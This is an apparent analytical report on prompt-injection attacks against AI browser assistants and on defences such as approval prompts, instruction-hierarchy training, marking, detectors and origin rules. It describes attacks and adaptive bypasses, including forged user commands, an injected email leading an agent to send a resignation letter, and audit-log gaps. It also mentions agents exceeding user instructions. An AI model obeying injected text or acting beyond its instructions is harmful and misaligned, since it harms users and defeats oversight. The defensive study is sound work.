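An attacker who can forge a user command needs only CTX_IN and CTX_OUT, not INJECTION. Private data can also leave the user's computer without an attack, because when another company runs the model, anything CTX_IN adds to the conversation goes to that company's servers.

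The makers of the tested browsers declined to coordinate disclosure, so Trail of Bits did not name them. Its tests are good evidence that each combination can work, but they do not show which current products still allow it.

### What the logs record

Suppose the assistant follows the hotel's instructions and uses delegated permission to read all 12 of the employee's reports. The expense system's log might list 12 reads under her name. An investigator could not tell from those entries whether she opened the reports herself, asked the assistant to read them, or knew nothing about most of the reads.

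The other arrangements can produce worse records. With a service account, the log may record only the application, not the employee using it. With maker credentials, it may record the colleague who built the agent instead of the employee using it.

Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps a separate type of record for its own activity. Microsoft says the record includes who used Copilot, when and where, and which files or other resources it accessed. If Copilot reads a file, the log shows an interaction with Copilot, not the user opening the file directly. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Zack Korman, who found a fault in these records, says this is the right approach.

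Copilot could summarise a file without leaving any record of the access. A user could cause this with a simple request, and it could also happen by accident. An employee planning to leave for a competitor could have read confidential files through Copilot unnoticed. Korman reported the problem in July 2025, and Microsoft told him it would release a full fix on August 17. He later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported it a year earlier.

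Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but told Korman it did not plan to notify customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) also says that the gap undermined the audit system's credibility. The fix doesn't restore records that were already missing, so a company investigating an incident from before August 2025 cannot assume that its log is complete.

GitLab, a service for managing software projects, records two identities when certain agents act, which it calls a composite identity. The agent's access token belongs to a service account but also contains the ID of the person who started the agent. If someone asks an agent to write tests, GitLab shows the resulting changes as made by the service account on that person's behalf, so they can be told apart from the person's own work. GitLab does not use composite identity for its interactive chat assistant.

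Even with a composite identity, the log would name the employee and the agent but not the hotel, which wrote the text that led the agent to read the other reports. The company would also need a record of what the model had read before each tool call and where each piece came from. That record would contain much of the private data the attacker wanted, so the company would have to restrict access to it as carefully as to the expense reports.

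## Approval prompts and what they can prove

Narrower permissions reduce what an attacker can reach, but an assistant allowed to send one email can still send the wrong one. Many products therefore use approval prompts, which ask the user to confirm an action before the assistant carries it out. A sound prompt proves that a person saw the real action and its target and agreed to that action once.

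### The four requirements

Suppose the employee in the expenses example asks her assistant to email her March report to her manager. Before sending it, the assistant shows her the recipient, the message and the attachment, with buttons to allow or deny the action.

An approval prompt can prove that a user agreed to an action only if a person answers it and it describes the action accurately. If another program can press the button, the prompt barely slows an attacker down. If an employee approves a prompt to email a report to their manager, but the software sends it to a different address, the employee has not agreed to the email that was sent.

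Her approval should cover only this action, so it shouldn't let the assistant send her other 11 reports, or send this one to the hotel. It should also expire after one use. Sending the same email twice is only a nuisance, but reusing a payment approval could cost her money.

An approval prompt can meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, it may accept clicks only from a person and still describe the action wrongly. Even a prompt that meets all four shows only that someone agreed, not that they read the description or understood the risk.

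### Failures in Claude's Chrome extension

While investigating ClaudeBleed in 2026, LayerX found that Claude's widely used extension did not tie approvals firmly to particular actions. A recorded approval was therefore poor evidence that the user had agreed to what Claude did next.

Manifold Security later found that the extension accepted a program's click as a person's. The click only started a task, so in the default mode at the time, the user still had to approve before Claude read any mail. The Hacker News reported that Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in that mode and 9.6 if the user had turned approvals off. Severity scores are partly judgment, but the difference suggests that a working approval prompt has some value even when the request behind it is forged.

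The approval requests that Anthropic added after LayerX's report only partly solved the problem. As of July 14, 2026, Anthropic had not released a patch for the issue Manifold found, and its current guides do not mention a fix for that issue or the one LayerX reported.

The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that approval prompts for Claude Dispatch also appeared where a malicious extension could answer them. It also reports that existing users still had access to the feature in early November.

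### Asking before each action or acting without asking

When Anthropic began its Chrome pilot in August 2025, users had to confirm high-risk actions such as publishing content and making purchases, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. Anthropic also offered an autonomous mode but did not recommend it. In Anthropic's tests of that mode, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without extra protections and 11.2% with them. The software developer Simon Willison called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a product was wise without completely reliable protection.

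A year later, Anthropic no longer required approval for every action. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* credits better defences for the change, including a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now lists three modes:

| Mode | Former name | What happens before an action |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Ask before acting | The user allows or denies it |
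| Automatically approve | None | A classifier checks it, and Claude sometimes asks the user |
| Skip all approvals | Act without asking | No automatic check and no pause to ask |

The automatic mode is the default in the newer Cowork panel. Anthropic recommends skipping approvals only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task. Tasks that involve reading comments or incoming mail will rarely meet that condition.

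Other products also tend to ask for approval either very often or hardly at all. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked the user to approve every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controlled a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions. The agents that used automatic review asked less often, but gave users little information about how the review worked and little control over it.

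### How often people approve without reading

The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

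In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers also became less careful as they saw more prompts. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

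In this test, human review added almost nothing to the classifier. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. There were 110 dangerous commands that got past both.

These results probably exaggerate the problem for an in-page assistant. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and most people can judge an unfamiliar email address more easily than a line of code. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it was about to make automatic review the default. But the decline over a session is hard to dismiss, and an assistant that asks about every click would soon show 50 prompts.

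Smaller studies have found similar results. In the 16-person user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three participants reported reading consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Yet 14 said low-stakes tasks were the only ones for which they would let a model decide when to ask. People apparently want the final decision on important actions even if they don't read most of the prompts.

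User review fails partly because approval prompts can leave out information the user needs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

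### Where the prompt appears

If the assistant displays its prompt inside a web page, any program that controls the page may be able to change the prompt's description or answer it in the user's place. A prompt in the browser's own interface, or in an extension's separate panel, is much safer, as long as the software rejects answers from anywhere else.

A page can still imitate the panel. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* describes how researchers used a malicious extension to draw convincing copies of the Comet and Atlas sidebars inside web pages. The copies gave genuine answers to most questions but could insert harmful links or commands. Clicking "allow" in a fake panel should not authorise the real assistant, because the click never reaches the real panel. But the fake can still trick the user into giving away a password.

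### Tying approval to one action

LayerX recommended that Anthropic tie each approval to a specific action and make it valid only once. When the user clicks "allow", the software can store a one-time token with the tool's name and every parameter of the action shown in the prompt, such as the recipient, message and attachment. Before the assistant acts, ordinary code checks that the action matches the stored details and that the token is unused, then cancels the token. If the model has changed the recipient since the user approved the action, the software has to request approval again.

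This check would prevent the agent from executing a different action from the one the user approved, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier research. It works best when the parameters describe the action's effect. An email tool takes a recipient and a message, but a clicking tool may take only a position on the screen, and the page determines what the click does. In ClaudeBleed, LayerX changed the page to make a risky action look harmless to Claude. An approval prompt that relied on Claude's description of that page would have shown the user the same false information.

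Exact matching also produces more prompts, because even correcting a typo in an approved email changes its parameters. Broader approvals require fewer prompts but are less precise. In the newer Claude panel, users can allow one action or all actions on a website. A site-wide approval for Gmail could cover both reading a newsletter and replying to a stranger, so it is closer to general permission than to consent to a particular action.

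*Options, Not Clicks* tested an intermediate design called ConLeash, which lets people approve actions within a boundary and doesn't prompt them again while the agent stays inside it. Participants chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with ordinary prompts. The design should reduce fatigue, but an attacker who steers the assistant can still act freely within the boundary.

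### Asking only about serious consequences

Assistants can also ask for approval only before actions such as purchases, messages and sharing. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies such rules for people without software backgrounds. Users set the rules in terms of spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information, so they don't need to know which tool does what. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts also show whether the user could undo the action, and warn more strongly if not. For example, drafting an email needs less attention than sending one.

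Asking for approval only before serious actions depends on recognising which actions are serious. Trail of Bits showed that opening a web address can send private data to an attacker, and few people would think of that as sending a message. If the software doesn't ask for approval before opening pages, it needs another way to stop such leaks.

### What current products always confirm

For Gemini in Chrome, Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, described several confirmations. Together with Anthropic's current guides, his account allows a rough comparison:

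| Action | Gemini in Chrome | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting a banking site | Asks | Asks |
| Visiting a site with personal medical information | Asks | No fixed confirmation listed |
| Signing in with a saved password | Asks before using Google's password manager | Asks before entering sensitive information |
| Buying something | Tries to ask, or has the user finish | Prohibited |
| Sending a message | Tries to ask | Depends on the mode |
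| Giving another service access | No separate rule listed | Asks in every mode |
| Changing the assistant's permissions | No separate rule listed | Asks in every mode |

Chrome checks sensitive sites against a fixed list, so text on a page cannot stop it from asking for approval on a listed site. For purchases and messages, Chrome can ask only if it recognises the action, and Parker acknowledges that Google is still working on unclear cases.

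Anthropic's rules also vary in strength. Claude asks before downloading a file even on a site where the user has allowed all actions, but the list of actions that need permission in every mode doesn't include downloads. Anthropic also prohibits Claude from following instructions in emails or web content. That prohibition works only if the model or a classifier recognises such instructions, and attackers design indirect prompt injections to avoid being recognised.

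### Useful friction or misplaced responsibility

The best argument for approval prompts is that users know what they meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Someone who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history, and a short question would establish whether they had.

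People also seem to pay more attention to some prompts than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate for plans suggests that users read them before answering. It doesn't show that they notice attacks, since many probably reject a plan because they want a different approach.

The argument against approval prompts is that they make users responsible for risks they cannot assess. The employee can recognise her manager's address, but she cannot tell whether hidden text in the hotel's invoice influenced the message. Anthropic tells users of its Chrome extension that they "remain responsible for all browser actions" that Claude takes for them. That rule is harsh on someone who approved an inaccurate description of the action, and harsher if another program started the task.

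Repeated approvals may also reflect fatigue rather than trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that people may keep approving requests out of habit or to get on with their work. If an assistant treats those approvals as a preference and stops asking, it gains permanent permission from a user who may not have been paying attention.

On balance, the evidence favours asking for approval rarely, before serious actions that the user can judge, such as sending a named file to a named person. Automatic checks can handle the many small steps better than a tired user can. If a task runs overnight, the software should leave the serious actions until the user returns.

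## Training, marking and detection

Because tired users approve most of what they see, developers also try to keep injected text from influencing the assistant. They train the model to prioritize the user's request over text on the page, mark text that comes from outside, and scan that text with a separate detector. These defences all depend on a model judging text correctly, so they can make attacks much less likely to succeed but cannot rule them out.

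### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early account of this training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returned. They then generated training examples in which lower-ranked text either agreed or conflicted with the instructions above it. The model learned to follow text that agreed and to answer as if it had never seen text that conflicted. The researchers treated every instruction in web pages and other tool results as a conflict.

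Training changes only how likely the model is to produce each reply or tool call. The model still takes in the same labeled context and produces the same kinds of output. In tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo became better at resisting attacks, including some kinds absent from its training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

*StruQ* (2024), by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, added a stricter input format called a structured query. The software puts the user's request in one slot and outside text in another, with reserved tokens between them, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the outside text. The researchers then trained models on examples in which the outside text contained commands and the correct answer did not follow them.

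StruQ resembles a standard defence for databases, in which the database interprets a query before anyone's data goes into it, so a hostile entry in a form can't change the query. A language model has no such step, so StruQ can keep the request and the data in separate slots but can only train the model to treat them differently.

The same group's *SecAlign* changed the training. Let *x* be a context in which outside text contains an injected command, *y*⁺ a reply to the user's request and *y*⁻ a reply that obeys the command. StruQ trains the model to make *y*⁺ more likely. SecAlign also makes *y*⁻ less likely, by increasing

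log P(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log P(*y*⁻ | *x*)

compared with its value before training. This is called preference training because each example pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one. In the group's tests, simple injections almost never worked against the trained models, and attacks that a computer had optimised against them worked less than 15% of the time. In 2025, Meta SecAlign applied the method to a much larger open model and gave it a separate role for untrusted input.

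Ranking is hard to learn partly because users often want an assistant to follow instructions on a page, such as a recipe or a guide to setting up a printer. Ignoring them all would make the assistant fail at these tasks, so it has to judge how much the user meant to delegate. It also has to recognise which text came from the page, and the way text is worded can lead it to misidentify the source.

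### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained on a fixed set of injections may learn to recognise only those. In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to keep producing new injections for its Atlas browser. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results, to train a second model to write them. This attacking model proposed an injection, a simulator ran the Atlas agent on it, and the attacking model used a record of the agent's reasoning and actions to improve the injection. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that had worked. In one of these, the user wanted an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's employer.

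OpenAI's attacking model has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which they normally can't. But it can find only the attacks its search reaches, and a criminal may search elsewhere. As The Decoder notes, OpenAI acknowledged that month that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

A later attacking model, GPT-Red, learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing during training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from August 2026 for the three versions of GPT-5.6. Indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts against Sol. The two Sol figures come from different tests, but they fit the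 idea that models find it harder to judge text in a tool result than a user's open attempt to override instructions. OpenAI measured these rates in its own test environments, so they do not estimate how often attackers succeed against real users.

### Marking untrusted text

Marking changes the model's input and needs no new training. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft described three versions, which they call spotlighting, in a 2024 paper. The software can put boundary markers around outside text, insert a special character between its words, or encode it in a form the model can decode. The developer's instructions explain the mark and tell the model not to obey any marked text. In the researchers' tests on GPT models, marking reduced the success rate of injections from over 50% to under 2%.

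Boundary markers are the weakest form of marking, because an attacker who knows them can imitate the closing marker and make the rest of the text appear to come from someone else. The software can prevent this by choosing a random marker for each request. Inserting a character between all the words gives even more protection, because it leaves no part of the text unmarked. Encoding separates the text most clearly, but a less capable model may misread it and do the user's task badly.

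All three versions fail if the model reads the mark correctly and obeys the text anyway. They also work poorly with screenshots, where the software has no words to mark and can only label the whole image. That label doesn't help much when the user wants the assistant to use most of what is in the image.

Marking adds little overhead and combines easily with other defences. Microsoft uses spotlighting together with firmer developer instructions and a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

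### Running a separate detector

A detector is usually a smaller model that reads a page, an email or another tool result before the assistant acts on it. It scores how likely the text is to contain instructions aimed at the assistant. If the score passes a threshold, the software can remove the text, warn the assistant or stop the task. The detector has no tools, so an injection can't make it send an email, but an attacker can word the injection so that the detector gives it a low score.

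Perplexity released a detector of this kind, BrowseSafe, in December 2025, with a set of test pages. The pages imitate the clutter of real websites and include harmless text that resembles a command. Detectors found injections in hidden code comments fairly easily, but had more trouble with commands rewritten as part of a page's visible text. The harmless text also made detectors less accurate. This suggests that detectors partly rely on clues such as odd placement, which an attacker can avoid.

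Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on pre-release tests of the model, describes detectors that the company calls probes. They inspect tool results and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. In a million pages, it would catch 95 of the 100 that contain an injection and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. If each alarm interrupted the user, people would soon learn to dismiss them. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more injections through.

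A product can make false alarms less disruptive with a milder response, such as continuing the task without the suspicious passage. But if that passage was a harmless hotel address, the assistant may book the wrong hotel.

### Measured attack success rates in browsers

Anthropic's August 2025 test of its Chrome extension used 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without extra protections and 11.2% with them. On a smaller set of four attack types that exist only in browsers, such as hidden form fields, the protections cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

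In November 2025, Anthropic compared a new version of the extension with the original, using an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques already known to work. Anthropic tested four models without safeguards, with the old safeguards and with improved ones. It emphasised an attack success rate of about 1%, which PYMNTS reports as a meaningful risk. The attacks differed from those in the August test, so the drop from 11.2% to about 1% doesn't measure how much the extension improved.

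The Fable 5.1 card, from September 2026, has the most detailed browser figures. The test used 110 environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. In each, the model always encountered an attack in a screenshot or the text of a page, and ordinary code checked whether the attack worked. Professional attackers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks were not adapted to the models in the table. Each attack was tried ten times.

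| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Attempts that succeeded, automatic mode | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

Automatic mode combines the probes with the classifier that checks actions. The models ran inside Claude Cowork, where users can't turn the probes off, so the "no safeguards" columns describe the model alone, not a product anyone can use. A Cowork user who approves actions manually would have the probes without the action classifier, and Anthropic gives no browser figure for that setup.

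The zero success rates are impressive, but a test of 110 scenarios could miss a fairly common weakness. If attacks could succeed in 2.7% of all comparable scenarios, a random sample of 110 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. Zenity had demonstrated attacks on Claude in Chrome a month earlier, though Anthropic may have changed the product in between. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

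Most of the successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1 were on older Claude models. When a classifier flags a request as possibly involving hacking or biology, the software passes it to one of these models. This happened in about 16% of attempts, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks, 20 of them against Claude Opus 4.8. When Fable 5.1 handled the request itself, attacks succeeded roughly 0.9% of the time. The safeguard against hacking and biology misuse therefore made users more vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), so these figures describe the previous version.

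The same model's results can differ from test to test. The Decoder reported that browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios when Anthropic released the model. In the September test, Opus 5 without safeguards failed in 7 of 110 scenarios.

The security company Gray Swan worked with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies to build another benchmark from attacks that people had submitted in public competitions. It covers coding, other tools and control of a computer's screen. At first, 2.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. The figure rose to 4.8% after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. On the new version, the success rate was 1.0% against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special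 protections against injection, while the other companies' public services may have had some.

These benchmarks also leave out attacks that take effect later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across separate sessions. A low attack success rate is therefore little evidence that an assistant would resist an injection that stores text in its memory and affects a conversation a month later.

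### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker whose first injection fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each independent injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Reducing the chance per attempt to 0.1% raises that number to 693.

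Real attempts are not independent, because some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose one assistant in every 100 always obeys an injection and the other 99 never do. A single attempt on a random assistant succeeds 1% of the time, and another 99 attempts on the same assistant don't improve the odds. If instead half the assistants never obey and the other half obey 2% of the time, the average is still 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts on a random assistant succeeds about 43% of the time. When success rates vary between targets, using the average as *p* makes the formula's result too high.

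A Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5 shows the effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the measured rates, and the last column applies the formula to the rate for one attempt:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for 100, presumably because attacks had already succeeded against the easier targets and the remaining ones were much harder. Successes were even more clustered in the browser test of Fable 5.1, where all 29 successes in 1,100 attempts came from ten of the 110 scenarios. If they had been spread at random, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one.

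An attacker who learns from failure can have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, which raises the total success rate. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a computer's screen without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The figures don't show how much the attacker learned, because learning raises the total while clustering lowers it.

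Attackers can also spread their attempts across many people. An email that works on 1% of assistants will compromise about ten users on average if it reaches 1,000, even if the attempts aren't independent. For an attacker who doesn't care whose account is stolen, sending more email is easier than improving the injection. An attacker who wants one particular finance director's files can't spread attempts this way and has to worry about being noticed.

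### Attacks designed around a defence

A defence that blocks a fixed list of attacks may fail as soon as an attacker studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules). They adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers. In the original evaluations, attack success rates had been near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and broke StruQ, Meta SecAlign, spotlighting and several detectors, among others.

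This is strong evidence against relying on results from fixed tests. It is less clear how long an attacker without the researchers' skills, computing power and access would need to do the same. The researchers also mostly tested defences one at a time, while a commercial product may use several together.

Newer tests address some of these limits. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports results from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained it on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks. The models in the table all used extended thinking, which means that they wrote out private reasoning before acting:

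| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on | Scenarios with a success, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |

Better attack training raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%, with the same scenarios and number of attempts. It also reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, so a comparison between two models can depend on the attacker. These are coding tests, and the rates in a browser may differ greatly.

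Fable 5.1 itself resisted attacks better than its row suggests. The stronger attacker succeeded only on requests passed to Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the total. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none led to a successful attack. But the software chose which requests to pass on, and those may have contained the most dangerous attacks, so this result does not show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the full set.

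The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by 80%, but given 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Against Sonnet 5, the probes cut the rate by only 19%. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the action classifier independently. If two layers were independent, their failure rates would multiply, so a 5% chance of getting past one and a 10% chance of getting past the other would leave a 0.5% chance of getting past both. The Sonnet 5 result suggests that a model and a detector can miss the same injections, which may happen when an injection resembles ordinary text.

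Anthropic calls the stronger test a "highly permissive threat model". Shade could rehearse on the exact system it was attacking, which real attackers usually can't do. It could also try repeatedly without risking detection, whereas repeated attempts make real attackers easier to detect. A defence that forces an attacker to make 700 attempts instead of 70 is therefore useful, even if it can still be beaten.

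The benefit of noticing failed attempts can be surprisingly large. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of leading the defender to shut the attacker out. If attempts are independent and the attacker keeps trying, the chance of success before being shut out is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* at 1% and *d* at only 5%, this is about 17%. Without any detection, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed eventually.

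The defenders' reply is weaker for consumer assistants than for a company's private system, because vendors can't count on every attacker starting from nothing. Anyone can subscribe to the same product and test hostile pages on their own account without alarming the eventual victim. The attacker won't know the victim's exact request or what is in the victim's inbox, but "summarise my mail" is an easy guess. Vendors can watch for accounts that seem to be rehearsing attacks and update the model before an attack is ready.

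### Why a forged user command gets through

A model trained to rank the user above a web page gives a forged user command the same authority as a real one, because both are labeled as coming from the user.

Marking would fail against CometJacking and ClaudeBleed because it depends on the software correctly identifying which text came from outside. In both attacks, the software treated the attacker's text as the user's, so it would have left that text unmarked. A probe that inspects only tool results would not examine the forged user message.

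A developer could also run the detector on user messages, but that would catch only commands the user would be unlikely to give. If an attacker forges an ordinary request, the detector receives the same input as when the user types it.

More generally, Chu divides an agent into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This claim overstates the difficulty of detecting crude forgeries but fits well-made ones.

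The published success rates don't cover forged commands. OpenAI's figure of 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol measures how often a user gets the model to break higher-ranking rules. An attacker who forges a command usually doesn't need the model to break any rules, because the user is allowed to read and send their own mail.

Text that users paste into their own messages causes a similar problem without forgery. When an employee pastes a supplier's email into the chat and asks for a reply, the message comes from the employee, but the supplier wrote most of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that the model became worse at resisting instructions in pasted text, even as it improved on web pages and tools. Anthropic's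 *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* also lists pasted text among the areas where developers may need to adjust for the new model.

Chat box software can usually detect when text is pasted rather than typed, so it could mark the pasted part as outside text before the message reaches the model. That would be a useful default, but people also paste instructions they wrote themselves in another document, so they would need a simple way to remove the mark.

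## Limits enforced by software outside the model

Training and detectors make it less likely that hostile text will steer the model. Developers can also use ordinary software to limit what the model can do when such text does steer it. Iqbal argues that these limits have to be in code outside the model, because text on a page cannot override them there. Browsers already have many such limits, but their designers assumed that a person was behind each action. For example, a browser may allow a pop-up only after the user clicks. If an assistant clicks instead, the click doesn't show that the user intended the action.

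### Separate sessions and narrow tools

The simplest limit is to give the assistant less access. The separate browser that Trail of Bits recommends does this by withholding the user's cookies and browsing history. A hostile page could still mislead the assistant into sending out anything the user had typed in the chat.

In the earlier example of emailing a summary of a news article, an isolated assistant could read the article, but Gmail would show it a sign-in page. The user could sign in for that task, but that would put the hostile page and the private mail in the same session again.

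Developers can also restrict which sites the assistant may contact. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that needs access to only two sites to copy customer records into Salesforce. Restricting sites works well for a fixed job like this. A general assistant can't have a short list of sites because its user may ask for any of them, and many popular sites display text from strangers, which could contain injected instructions. The paper also recommends that the software inspect each button before pressing it and block presses of sensitive ones, regardless of the model's output.

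### The origin rule

Trail of Bits' longer-term proposal extends the same-origin policy to the assistant. The software keeps a list of origins for each chat session. It adds the origin of every page that a tool loads, and counts each attached file as a separate origin. The list then determines which requests the assistant's tools may make:

- **No origin listed:** the tools may make requests freely.
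- **One origin listed:** they may make requests only to that origin.
- **Several origins listed:** they may make no requests, because the software cannot tell which origin influenced the model's output.

Web search results contain text from many sites, so Trail of Bits would count a search as several origins and allow it only when the list is empty. After one search, the assistant could therefore make no further requests in that session, even to open a result.

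The rule also blocks the article-to-email request, even when no attack is involved. Once the assistant has loaded the article, the list contains the news site, so the assistant can't open Gmail. If it opens Gmail first, it can't load the article. If it manages to read both pages, the list contains two origins and the software refuses to send the email. Like a theft, the request involves text from one site influencing an action on another.

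The same strictness would have stopped Brave's attack on Comet. After reading the Reddit page, the assistant could not have opened Gmail to get the login code, however persuasive the comment was. But the rule doesn't help when the attacker and the private data share an origin. A hostile message on Instagram could still lead the assistant to copy other Instagram messages into a chat with the attacker.

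Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that an origin rule is neither sufficient nor necessary for security, because it misses leaks within one site and forbids many transfers that users want.

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, asks the user for approval where Trail of Bits' rule would block the action. When the assistant reads data, SOPGuard labels the data with its origin, and it copies that label to any text the model writes from the data. Before the assistant writes to a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with the page's origin and asks for approval if they differ. In the email example, the summary has the news site's label, so the user has to approve before the assistant writes it into Gmail.

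On the researchers' benchmark, SOPGuard reduced unapproved transfers between origins to zero. This shows that it paused every such transfer in the test, but not that tired users would refuse the harmful ones. SOPGuard increased running time by about 2% to 6% and had no clear effect on how many tasks the browser completed.

### Chrome's layers

Google announced Chrome's auto browse feature on January 28, 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). Parker had described its security design the month before. Because the assistant has to work across several sites, Chrome combines looser limits on origins with checks on individual actions.

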